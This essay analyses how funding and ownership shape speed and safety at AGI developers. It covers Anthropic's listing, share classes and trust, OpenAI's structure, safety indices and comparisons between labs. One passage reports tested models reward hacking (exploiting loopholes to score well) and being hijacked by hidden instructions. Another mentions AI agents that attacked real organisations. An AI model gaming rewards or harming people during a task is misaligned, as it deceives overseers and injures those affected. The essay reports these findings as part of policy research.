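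Private investors can also negotiate conditions that someone buying a few listed shares can't. SoftBank, for example, made part of its 2025 investment depend on OpenAI changing its structure. Staying private protects OpenAI from a daily share price, but it can leave the company with a few investors who have more bargaining power.

The prospect of a listing could also weaken OpenAI's safeguards before it sells any shares. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, Fried, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 settlement. He is less worried about OpenAI removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation still has to focus on safety and can veto safety decisions.

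At a New York Times conference in the week Anthropic listed, Altman described the race between AI companies as "a bad thing" and said the moment called for more caution.

### How much Anthropic raised

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR. The total, $107.3 billion, is about three quarters of what it had raised up to June. NPR calls the $81.3 billion a record, although the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts SpaceX's June listing at about $86 billion. Anthropic raised more than SpaceX if the private placement is included.

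In a listing, the company may receive only part of the money that buyers spend. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published on 26 October, says that existing shareholders would also sell some of their shares and keep the proceeds.

The public bought only a small part of Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters had expected, $81.3 billion would buy about 5.4% of the company. More shares will reach the market as employees and earlier investors sell.

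### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
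| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% lets them choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect and defeat any shareholder proposal. Together they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so their total voting power is slightly higher.

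Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The founders own about 10% of the total, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Giving those shares away wouldn't reduce the votes attached to the Class F share.

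Each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes will be too. The Class F and Class E shares both disappear once the number of founders still in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

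Reuters reports in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the board will then split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once. The trust will continue to elect a majority.

Anthropic's first draft gave the founders no special voting power. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts, finds that control at first rested with the trust alone and that the company added the Class F share later. Without that share, public investors could have gained a say in electing the other three directors.

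The listing also reduced the formal power of Anthropic's venture investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The founders now effectively control that seat. Venture investors who think Anthropic is moving too slowly can sell their shares, but they no longer have a guaranteed voice on the board.

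Arrangements like this are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests that investors will tolerate a powerful founder if they expect to make money. It doesn't show that founder control caused the higher returns, because popular companies can more easily get investors to accept few votes.

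### When founders can override the trust

Anthropic's trust can still lose its power. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could together take away the trust's control.

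Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both he and Tallarita mention employees, so the seven founders' 50.1% presumably doesn't decide this vote, even if they all agree.

Under the original rules, a supermajority of shareholders could end the trust without the founders' consent, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a threshold that would rise over time. The new rule protects the trust better from outside investors, because any one founder can stop them from ending it. But if the founders all agree to end it, they now need only an ordinary majority of shareholders. That is a weakness because the trust's job includes supervising the founders, although outside investors may have been the greater danger once anyone could buy shares.

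Shareholders who want to defend the trust will find it hard to go to court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that they must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares, excluding the founders' Class F share, for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would probably be worth $100 billion or more. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but outside shareholders would want to sue mainly when those three had failed to enforce it.

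The trust can also be weak because it is slow. In early October, shortly before a listing, one of its four board seats was vacant, so its directors made up only half of the board, and loops found that the chief executive could break a tie. One would expect the trustees to want their full majority at such a time.

### Who decides on a release?

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors, who could then dismiss him. Management makes the day-to-day decisions about releases. Before each release, a team at Anthropic checks whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the company may then delay the release or restrict access. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough.

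An important exception, Sharma reports, is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve Anthropic's risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger rivals already create. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, states that the trust can stop company decisions, and this approval requirement is the clearest example.

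The exception covers the most dangerous situation in the race model, when a company feels that caution is pointless because others will go ahead anyway. It gives the trustees much more direct power than the right to elect directors does. But it applies only if someone decides that a case relies "heavily" on rivals, and managers who want to release a model have a reason to base their case on something else.

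The board's safety and risk committee is another check. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about testing products that can harm people, but neither is known for work on AI.

Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on releases. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

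### Bills that continue during a pause

Amazon and Google have no votes, but their contracts give Anthropic a reason to keep earning. The company has agreed to pay its largest suppliers whether or not it uses their computing power. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Mowshowitz estimates that its computing commitments total about $800 billion. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report of around $450 billion in mostly non-cancelable cloud agreements over seven to ten years.

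Spread evenly, the $450 billion cloud bill comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, the cloud bill would take between two thirds and nearly all of its revenue, before staff costs.

Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's cloud bills over 90 days would be between $11 billion and $16 billion. The company had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to pay the larger sum eight times even if it sold nothing. In practice, it would keep selling its older models while it tested a new one. The money from the listing makes a pause even easier to afford.

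A delay of a few months therefore wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic. A longer one could be much harder if customers moved to a competitor, because the company would have less revenue to pay for computing power it had reserved years earlier. The payments may also rise over time instead of being spread evenly, and then Anthropic would need its planned growth to cover them.

Investors' expectations are already very high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than in the previous quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Mowshowitz still called this "not good growth", and he reports that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on prediction markets. A company with such investors has a strong reason not to miss a launch date, even when it has plenty of cash.

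Anthropic has also told investors that its future depends on speed. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if this fails. He also expects Anthropic to slow down only if its rivals do, so shareholders have little reason to expect it to pause for long on its own.

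### What the prospectus tells investors

The Los Angeles Times counted nearly 100 pages describing risks in the 318-page prospectus. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies don't develop and deploy it responsibly. It also admits that its safeguards may be inadequate and that people or systems may get around its limits.

Other warnings are about what safety might cost shareholders. The company may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". If Anthropic holds back a model and its shares fall, these warnings will make it difficult for investors to claim they weren't told of the risk.

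But the same statements would help Anthropic defend itself if one of its models did serious damage. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound as normal as possible. He notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. Investors learn little from a frank sentence about extinction if the rest of the document treats safety as one business problem among many.

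Going public forced Anthropic to reveal things that outsiders had wanted to know for years. The trust agreement was private until October, when Anthropic filed it with its prospectus. Before then, outsiders could only infer that any way of overriding the trust must be in the agreement. They can now also see Anthropic's computing contracts and finances, and compare its later conduct with what it told investors. Going public doesn't require Anthropic to publish more safety test results, which would be more useful for judging a particular model.

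The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listings, reviews these documents. The Legal 500 comparison shows that a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" was gone by the final version. According to the prospectus, one measure of Anthropic's revenue includes sales to customers it later cuts off for breaking its usage rules. Cutting off these customers can therefore make growth look worse, which gives the company a small financial reason to be lenient.

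Ordinary shareholders don't always push for speed. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise policy issues at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement over children's safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, much as Anthropic's founders do at Anthropic. The Class F share protects Anthropic from investors who want a faster release, but also from investors who think it has become reckless.

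### Should everyone be able to own part of an AGI company?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader case for selling shares to the public in his 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposed that one or more companies would develop AGI under government oversight, and people around the world could invest in them. He compares this model with a national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a jointly owned enterprise like Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites.

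The model is attractive partly because it relies on companies, stock exchanges and property rights, which already have established rules. Governments wouldn't have to design and agree on a new world body before AGI arrived. Broad investment would also spread the profits beyond a few founders and one country. Foreign governments and pension funds that owned shares would gain more from the project's success, so they would have less reason to sabotage it or start a competitor.

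In the race model, this would reduce enmity (*e*). If a leader that is 0.6 ahead gains nothing from a rival's success, *e* is 1 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader owns enough of its rivals to value their success at 0.3, *e* falls to 0.7, its safety level rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, and the chance of disaster falls to 14%.

But this works only if the people who decide how fast to develop AGI own shares in rival companies. A pension fund might hold shares in Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and have no preference about which of them builds AGI first. Under Anthropic's share structure, that fund can't outvote the founders, whose fortunes are mostly in Anthropic. Giving outside shareholders more votes would make the argument stronger, but it would also give more power to those who care mainly about the next quarter's results.

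The gains would also be very unequal, because people without savings can't buy many shares. Early investors may already have made much of the profit by the time a company lists. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its last large private round, so someone who bought at $1.5 trillion missed all the earlier gains. A government could buy shares for all its citizens, but the poorest countries would have the least to invest.

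Foreign shareholders would also depend on the government of the country where the company is based. If AGI became a matter of national security, that government might restrict their rights or take control of the company. Their shares would give them a legal claim, but perhaps not one they could enforce against a government that controlled the most powerful technology in the world.

Bostrom's proposal is more convincing as a way to share the profits from AGI than as a way to make companies careful. Anthropic's listing, for example, lets new shareholders profit from the company but gives them almost no control over how it develops AI.

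### New fortunes at Anthropic

The listing made many of the people who build Claude very rich. NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most shareholders must wait 180 days to sell all their shares, but the company allows some earlier sales, including larger ones after it reports earnings. The founders can sell some shares after the first-quarter results.

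Employees who plan to sell on those dates will want good news beforehand. A safety researcher who objects to a launch might now lower the value of her colleagues' savings and her own. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell University, told NPR that the new fortunes would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company. The money could also have the opposite effect, because employees who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign.

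Amodei answered these concerns on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. He argued that having more money made this easier. More money does help the company pay for a delay, but his promise is weaker than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. The new promise sets no threshold at which training must stop, and Anthropic's own managers will usually decide when they are confident enough.

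## Comparing the cases: does the source of money explain speed and safety?

In less than six years, Anthropic took money from people worried about AI and from venture funds, cloud companies and the stock market. Its record alone can't show how each source affected the company, but comparing it with other projects can rule out some explanations. The table separates backers' formal rights from the informal power they get when a project depends on them.

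| Project and main backers | Backers' formal power | Backers' informal power | Pace | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog: sponsors, small grants, volunteers | Little or none | Could stop paying developers | Slow, with much unfinished code | Published proposals, mostly not put into practice |
| SingularityNET: token buyers | Votes on some changes | Could sell tokens and lower the price | A marketplace but no AGI | Promised benevolent AI; unknown who could stop a release |
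| DeepMind before 2014: venture investors | At least one board seat | Could refuse the next round | No significant product | Founders negotiated an ethics board when they sold |
| Google DeepMind: Google | Full ownership | Computing power | Slow to release chatbots, then fast after ChatGPT | Safety framework from 2024; late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI: donors, then Microsoft and others | Minority stakes; some could reclaim money | Data centres and further funding | Fast, especially since 2022 | Shorter tests in 2024; training pauses and a shelved model in 2026 |
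| EleutherAI: companies that donated chips | None known | Could withhold chips | A smaller model 20 months after GPT-3 | Much safety research; nobody responsible for vetoes |
| BigScience: French public computing grant | Unknown | Supercomputer time | Matched GPT-3's size two years later | Ethical charter and a licence that bans some uses |
| Anthropic: worried individuals, then funds, cloud companies and the public | Votes for some, but the founders can outvote them; none for Amazon and Google | Chips, cloud sales and staged payments | Held Claude back in 2022, fast since | First frontier safety policy; dropped its pledge to pause |
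| Conjecture: venture investors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kept risky findings private |
| Safe Superintelligence: venture funds, Nvidia, Alphabet | Unknown | Chips and further funding | No release by early October 2026 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek: founder's firm, then outside investors | No votes for most outsiders | Unknown | A notable model every few months | Late safety results for R1, none in the V4 report |
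| xAI: Musk and venture investors, then SpaceX | Can't outvote Musk | Can make new money more expensive | Very fast | Grok 4 report six weeks late; repeated public failures |

Almost every kind of backer has funded a fast project, while most of the slow projects had little money. The main exception is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised billions and released nothing. Conjecture and SSI would be the best test of whether venture money can pay for caution, because safety was a large part of what they offered investors, but they are also the two cases with the most missing information.

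### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and applies the same standards to each. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

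| Company | Main source of money by June 2026 | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors and cloud companies | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | Private investors and Microsoft | C (2.28) | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | C (2.01) | C | D | C− |
| Meta | Its own established business | D+ (1.32) | D− | F | D+ |
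| Z.ai | Stock market since January | D− (0.88) | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | D− (0.87) | C− | F | D− |
| xAI | Musk and private investors, then SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Founder's firm | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Private investors | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

These grades show no clear link to the source of money. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral, which all relied on private investors, average 1.48. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which could draw on an established business, average 1.40. That difference is tiny compared with the 2.33 gap between Anthropic and Mistral, both in the first group. But SpaceX bought xAI in February, and moving xAI to the second group changes the averages to 1.76 and 1.21. Because the comparison depends so much on how one company is classified, it can't support a firm conclusion either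 way.

The index also shows a similar retreat from safety promises at companies with very different ownership and control. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. A trust elects directors at Anthropic, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind belongs to a parent company, and Meta is a listed company whose founder controls the vote. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

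None of these owners settled who can stop a release, either. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

### Problems with the index

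The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth in the previous edition (Fortune, 2025) to seventh. Some of that fall may be due to not answering, though the reviewers also criticised xAI for Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children.

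The institute acknowledges it can't check most of what companies tell it. It also warns that its reliance on documents may undervalue safety culture, which a comparison of funding needs to measure. A company could write an excellent whistleblowing policy and still punish the people who use it. Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far below Anthropic's 5.7, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

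Some of the judgments are debatable. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that proposal and still be careful. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on AI risk, and someone who doubts those risks might grade existential safety quite differently. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Besides measuring safety, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies to counter the rewards for putting profit first.

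Another problem is that the governance grade takes a company's legal structure into account. Anthropic gets credit for having a trust, so its high grade can't prove that the trust works. The five letter grades other than governance average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, so governance isn't the only reason Anthropic came first.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The index is decent evidence that Anthropic has more safety procedures than xAI, but weak evidence for small differences, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It leaves out EleutherAI, SSI and Conjecture, so it can't show what volunteers or safety-minded investors achieve.

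### Testing the models instead of the policies

The safety company Gray Swan tests how models behave when they act as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the company's results for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

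Google did far better at resisting hijacking through hidden instructions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Argon and Flash are different models, but the same parent company paid for both. A single safety score for Google would hide this difference, as would any theory that predicts a company's safety from its owner.

Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so OpenAI's excellent result should be treated with some caution. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It has developed new tests with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model still came last on hidden instructions, with a failure rate of 94.3%.

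Transparency doesn't follow funding closely either. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports the results of an annual transparency index by researchers at Stanford and three other universities. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed their criteria. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. DeepSeek scored poorly even though it publishes its models' weights, because publishing weights doesn't disclose what data the models were trained on.

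### Similar money, different records

Anthropic and xAI both raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors and started as benefit corporations. But Anthropic published a safety policy before any other major company, while xAI missed its own deadline for one. On the Future of Life Institute's scale for whistleblowing policies, Anthropic scored 5.7 and xAI scored 1.0. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes about 12 times as often as Anthropic's models.

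Venture investors evidently will fund either approach, so their money can't explain why the two companies differ so much, though investors may have pushed both to move faster. The founders are a more likely explanation, along with Anthropic's two-year head start and its business customers, who have more reason to want a predictable model than people looking for an entertaining chatbot on X.

DeepSeek had no outside investors during the period the index covers and Mistral had plenty, but both failed on safety. A company can therefore do little safety work, or move as fast as DeepSeek, without pressure from outside investors.

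DeepSeek received an F, but a company that does little safety work itself can still make that work easier for others. The institute notes that DeepSeek publishes partly trained copies of its models as well as finished ones, which helps outside researchers study how abilities develop. EleutherAI released Pythia for the same purpose.

EleutherAI had very little money, but it could still build models for other researchers and run a serious experiment on removing dangerous knowledge. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took about half a million dollars' worth of computing power, less than 1/200 of Anthropic's first funding round. However, EleutherAI couldn't study the most capable systems, because it didn't have them, and it had no say in how their developers used them. A safety-minded group can avoid commercial pressure fairly cheaply if it is willing to stay behind the frontier.

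### Weiss's doubts about special structures

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are meant to keep investors' interests from deciding everything. Weiss argues that other start-ups should be encouraged to copy them only if the structure improves decisions and that benefit is worth any investment and talent it drives away. He doubts that most such structures would meet either condition.

Weiss's first reason is that a company can give independent directors all the votes and still need its backers' cash and data centres. Founders also have informal power, because investors and staff may follow them if they leave. Directors could resist this pressure only if they were willing to let the company fail rather than accept an avoidable risk. He thinks such directors would also be bad for society, which would lose products that were useful despite their flaws.

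The second reason is that independence doesn't give directors knowledge. Weiss distinguishes understanding how the technology works from understanding what it may do to society. If an AI system controls nuclear missiles and nobody can see how it picks targets, anyone can tell that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. The hard part is technical, and the system's builders probably understand that best. A program that picks songs is much simpler, but judging whether it will narrow people's tastes or reinforce prejudice takes some knowledge of society, so outside directors are more likely to be useful there.

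A poorly informed director can also be too cautious. If the founders correctly say that a feature is safe, a director who doesn't understand it may suspect that they are motivated by the value of their shares, and block the feature.

The reversal of Altman's dismissal in 2023 supports the first argument. It also supports part of the second, although the directors' main complaint was that Altman hadn't been candid with them. An expert on neural networks would have had the same difficulty if he was withholding information.

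Anthropic is a harder case for Weiss because no single backer could easily shut it down. The more obvious weakness of its trust is in the formal rules, which let the founders and employees together remove the trust's control.

### The case for having them anyway

Weiss accepts that formal control matters and that directors without a financial stake have fewer reasons to act against the public. His argument about knowledge seems weaker for large AI companies than for new ones. He says founders' knowledge advantage is greatest before there is a product, when outsiders have nothing to examine. A company with finished models can let outsiders test them, and its directors can ask those testers for advice. Weiss also suggests that professional overseers could serve several start-ups, which would spread the cost. These overseers would gain experience that a director of one company lacks.

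An overcautious director is also much less of a problem than one who misses a serious danger, provided that the product eventually comes out and a rival doesn't cause the same disaster in the meantime. In the earlier example of an investor deciding whether to delay a release, society lost 2 from a needless delay and 200 from a disaster. A director could therefore impose 100 needless delays for every disaster prevented before the losses were equal.

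Special structures have also done some good that pressure from a share price wouldn't have. OpenAI's nonprofit status let two attorneys general negotiate over its restructuring, whereas an ordinary start-up wouldn't have had to consult them. Anthropic's trust must approve certain risk reports. Both powers require someone outside management to consider a decision, though neither guarantees that the decision will be good.

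The evidence is mixed on whether an unusual corporate structure makes it harder to raise money. Weiss cites a study that counted only 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019, against 50,000 venture investments overall. That may reflect founders' habits more than investors' dislike of the structure. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised more than almost any other start-up, so an unusual structure clearly doesn't deter investors who badly want a stake in a company. But it did affect the terms at OpenAI, where investors could reclaim billions if the structure didn't change. A less sought-after company might not have raised the money at all.

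### Did the money change the founders, or did the founders choose the money?

Founders and backers choose each other, which makes the effect of funding hard to measure. Suppose there are ten careful founders and ten hasty ones, and the source of their money has no effect on how they behave. If eight of the careful founders and two of the hasty ones take money from patient backers, 80% of the projects with patient backers will be careful, compared with 20% of the others. That difference could be mistaken for an effect of patient money.

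Something like this happened at Anthropic, whose founders were already worried about AI and looked for investors who felt the same. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Those three companies took the top three places in the index, although each has a different kind of owner, so the founders' beliefs seem to explain more than the kind of owner does. They can't explain everything, because Musk also helped found OpenAI over fears about AI and then ran xAI very differently. Delaney and colleagues also expect that profit may matter more to such companies as the sums grow.

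One way to reduce the problem is to follow the same project as its funding changes. DeepMind kept its aim and its founders after Google bought it in 2014, and it did not suddenly rush to release products. OpenAI took on its first investors in 2019 while it was still holding back the full version of GPT-2. Both cases suggest that investors' money does not make companies careless within months. The effect could be slower, since OpenAI needed several years to build up the staff, cloud bills and valuation that made later delays so expensive.

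Some companies changed their behaviour while their funding stayed the same. Google released its chatbot within four months of ChatGPT, although the same parent company was still funding it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index without a change in its type of owner, and reviewers noticed a change of attitude after it replaced some of its leaders. These cases suggest that rivals and leadership affect behaviour separately from funding.

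OpenAI and Anthropic are still close in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of overall ability and was three points behind on another. A company with such a small lead can't pause for long and expect to stay ahead. But rivalry doesn't determine every decision, since both companies stopped some of their training in 2026 after their agents attacked real organisations.

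The cost of computing power is harder to separate from funding, because it is the main reason AGI projects need so much money. OpenAI might have stayed a nonprofit if a competitive cluster had cost $5 million a year. If training became much cheaper, projects could be more independent of their backers, but more projects could also join the race.

Governments can change the pace of AGI projects without owning a stake in them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model within days of the model's release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after this limited preview. The two companies had different backers but faced much the same intervention.

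A company's country also predicts one sign of safety better than its funding does. All five American companies in the index had published a safety framework, and none of the other four had. American law can't be the original reason, because Anthropic published its policy in 2023, well before California passed its law on frontier AI. But the institute links recent improvements to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. It also warns that Chinese companies answer to a different system, in which official standards and even draft rules can matter more than public promises. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which suggests that strict laws aren't enough.

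### Which predictions held up?

The prediction about rivals fits the cases best. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all moved faster or relaxed a rule when they had close competitors, even though their money came from different sources. The evidence is weaker for testing, because outsiders know much more about how long OpenAI spent on it than about how long Google and Anthropic did.

New competitors also seem to have made existing ones hurry, as the race model predicts. Venture money helped create several of the newcomers, but Microsoft's money mattered at least as much in OpenAI's case. The prediction that mergers would make companies more careful remains untested. Google combined two labs in 2023 to speed up, but it already owned both, so the merger didn't remove a rival.

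The cases offer little support for the idea that owners with other businesses at risk would be more cautious. It fits Google fairly well, but only until ChatGPT appeared. Musk had other companies to protect, yet xAI was less careful than Anthropic, which had no other business.

Customers seem to push companies to prevent everyday failures. Seven of the nine companies in the index scored higher on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. This fits Tsoy's model, though the reviewers may have set a stricter standard for existential safety, where nobody yet has a good solution. Delaney and colleagues expect some neglected topics, such as the safety of many AI systems interacting, to progress slowly unless governments, donors or universities pay for the work.

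OpenAI's profit cap was too high to show whether capped investors are more patient.

The prediction about openness is only partly tested, because none of the leading companies has published the weights of its best model. DeepSeek published its weights, and US government researchers used them to find serious weaknesses, but people had already downloaded the models by then.
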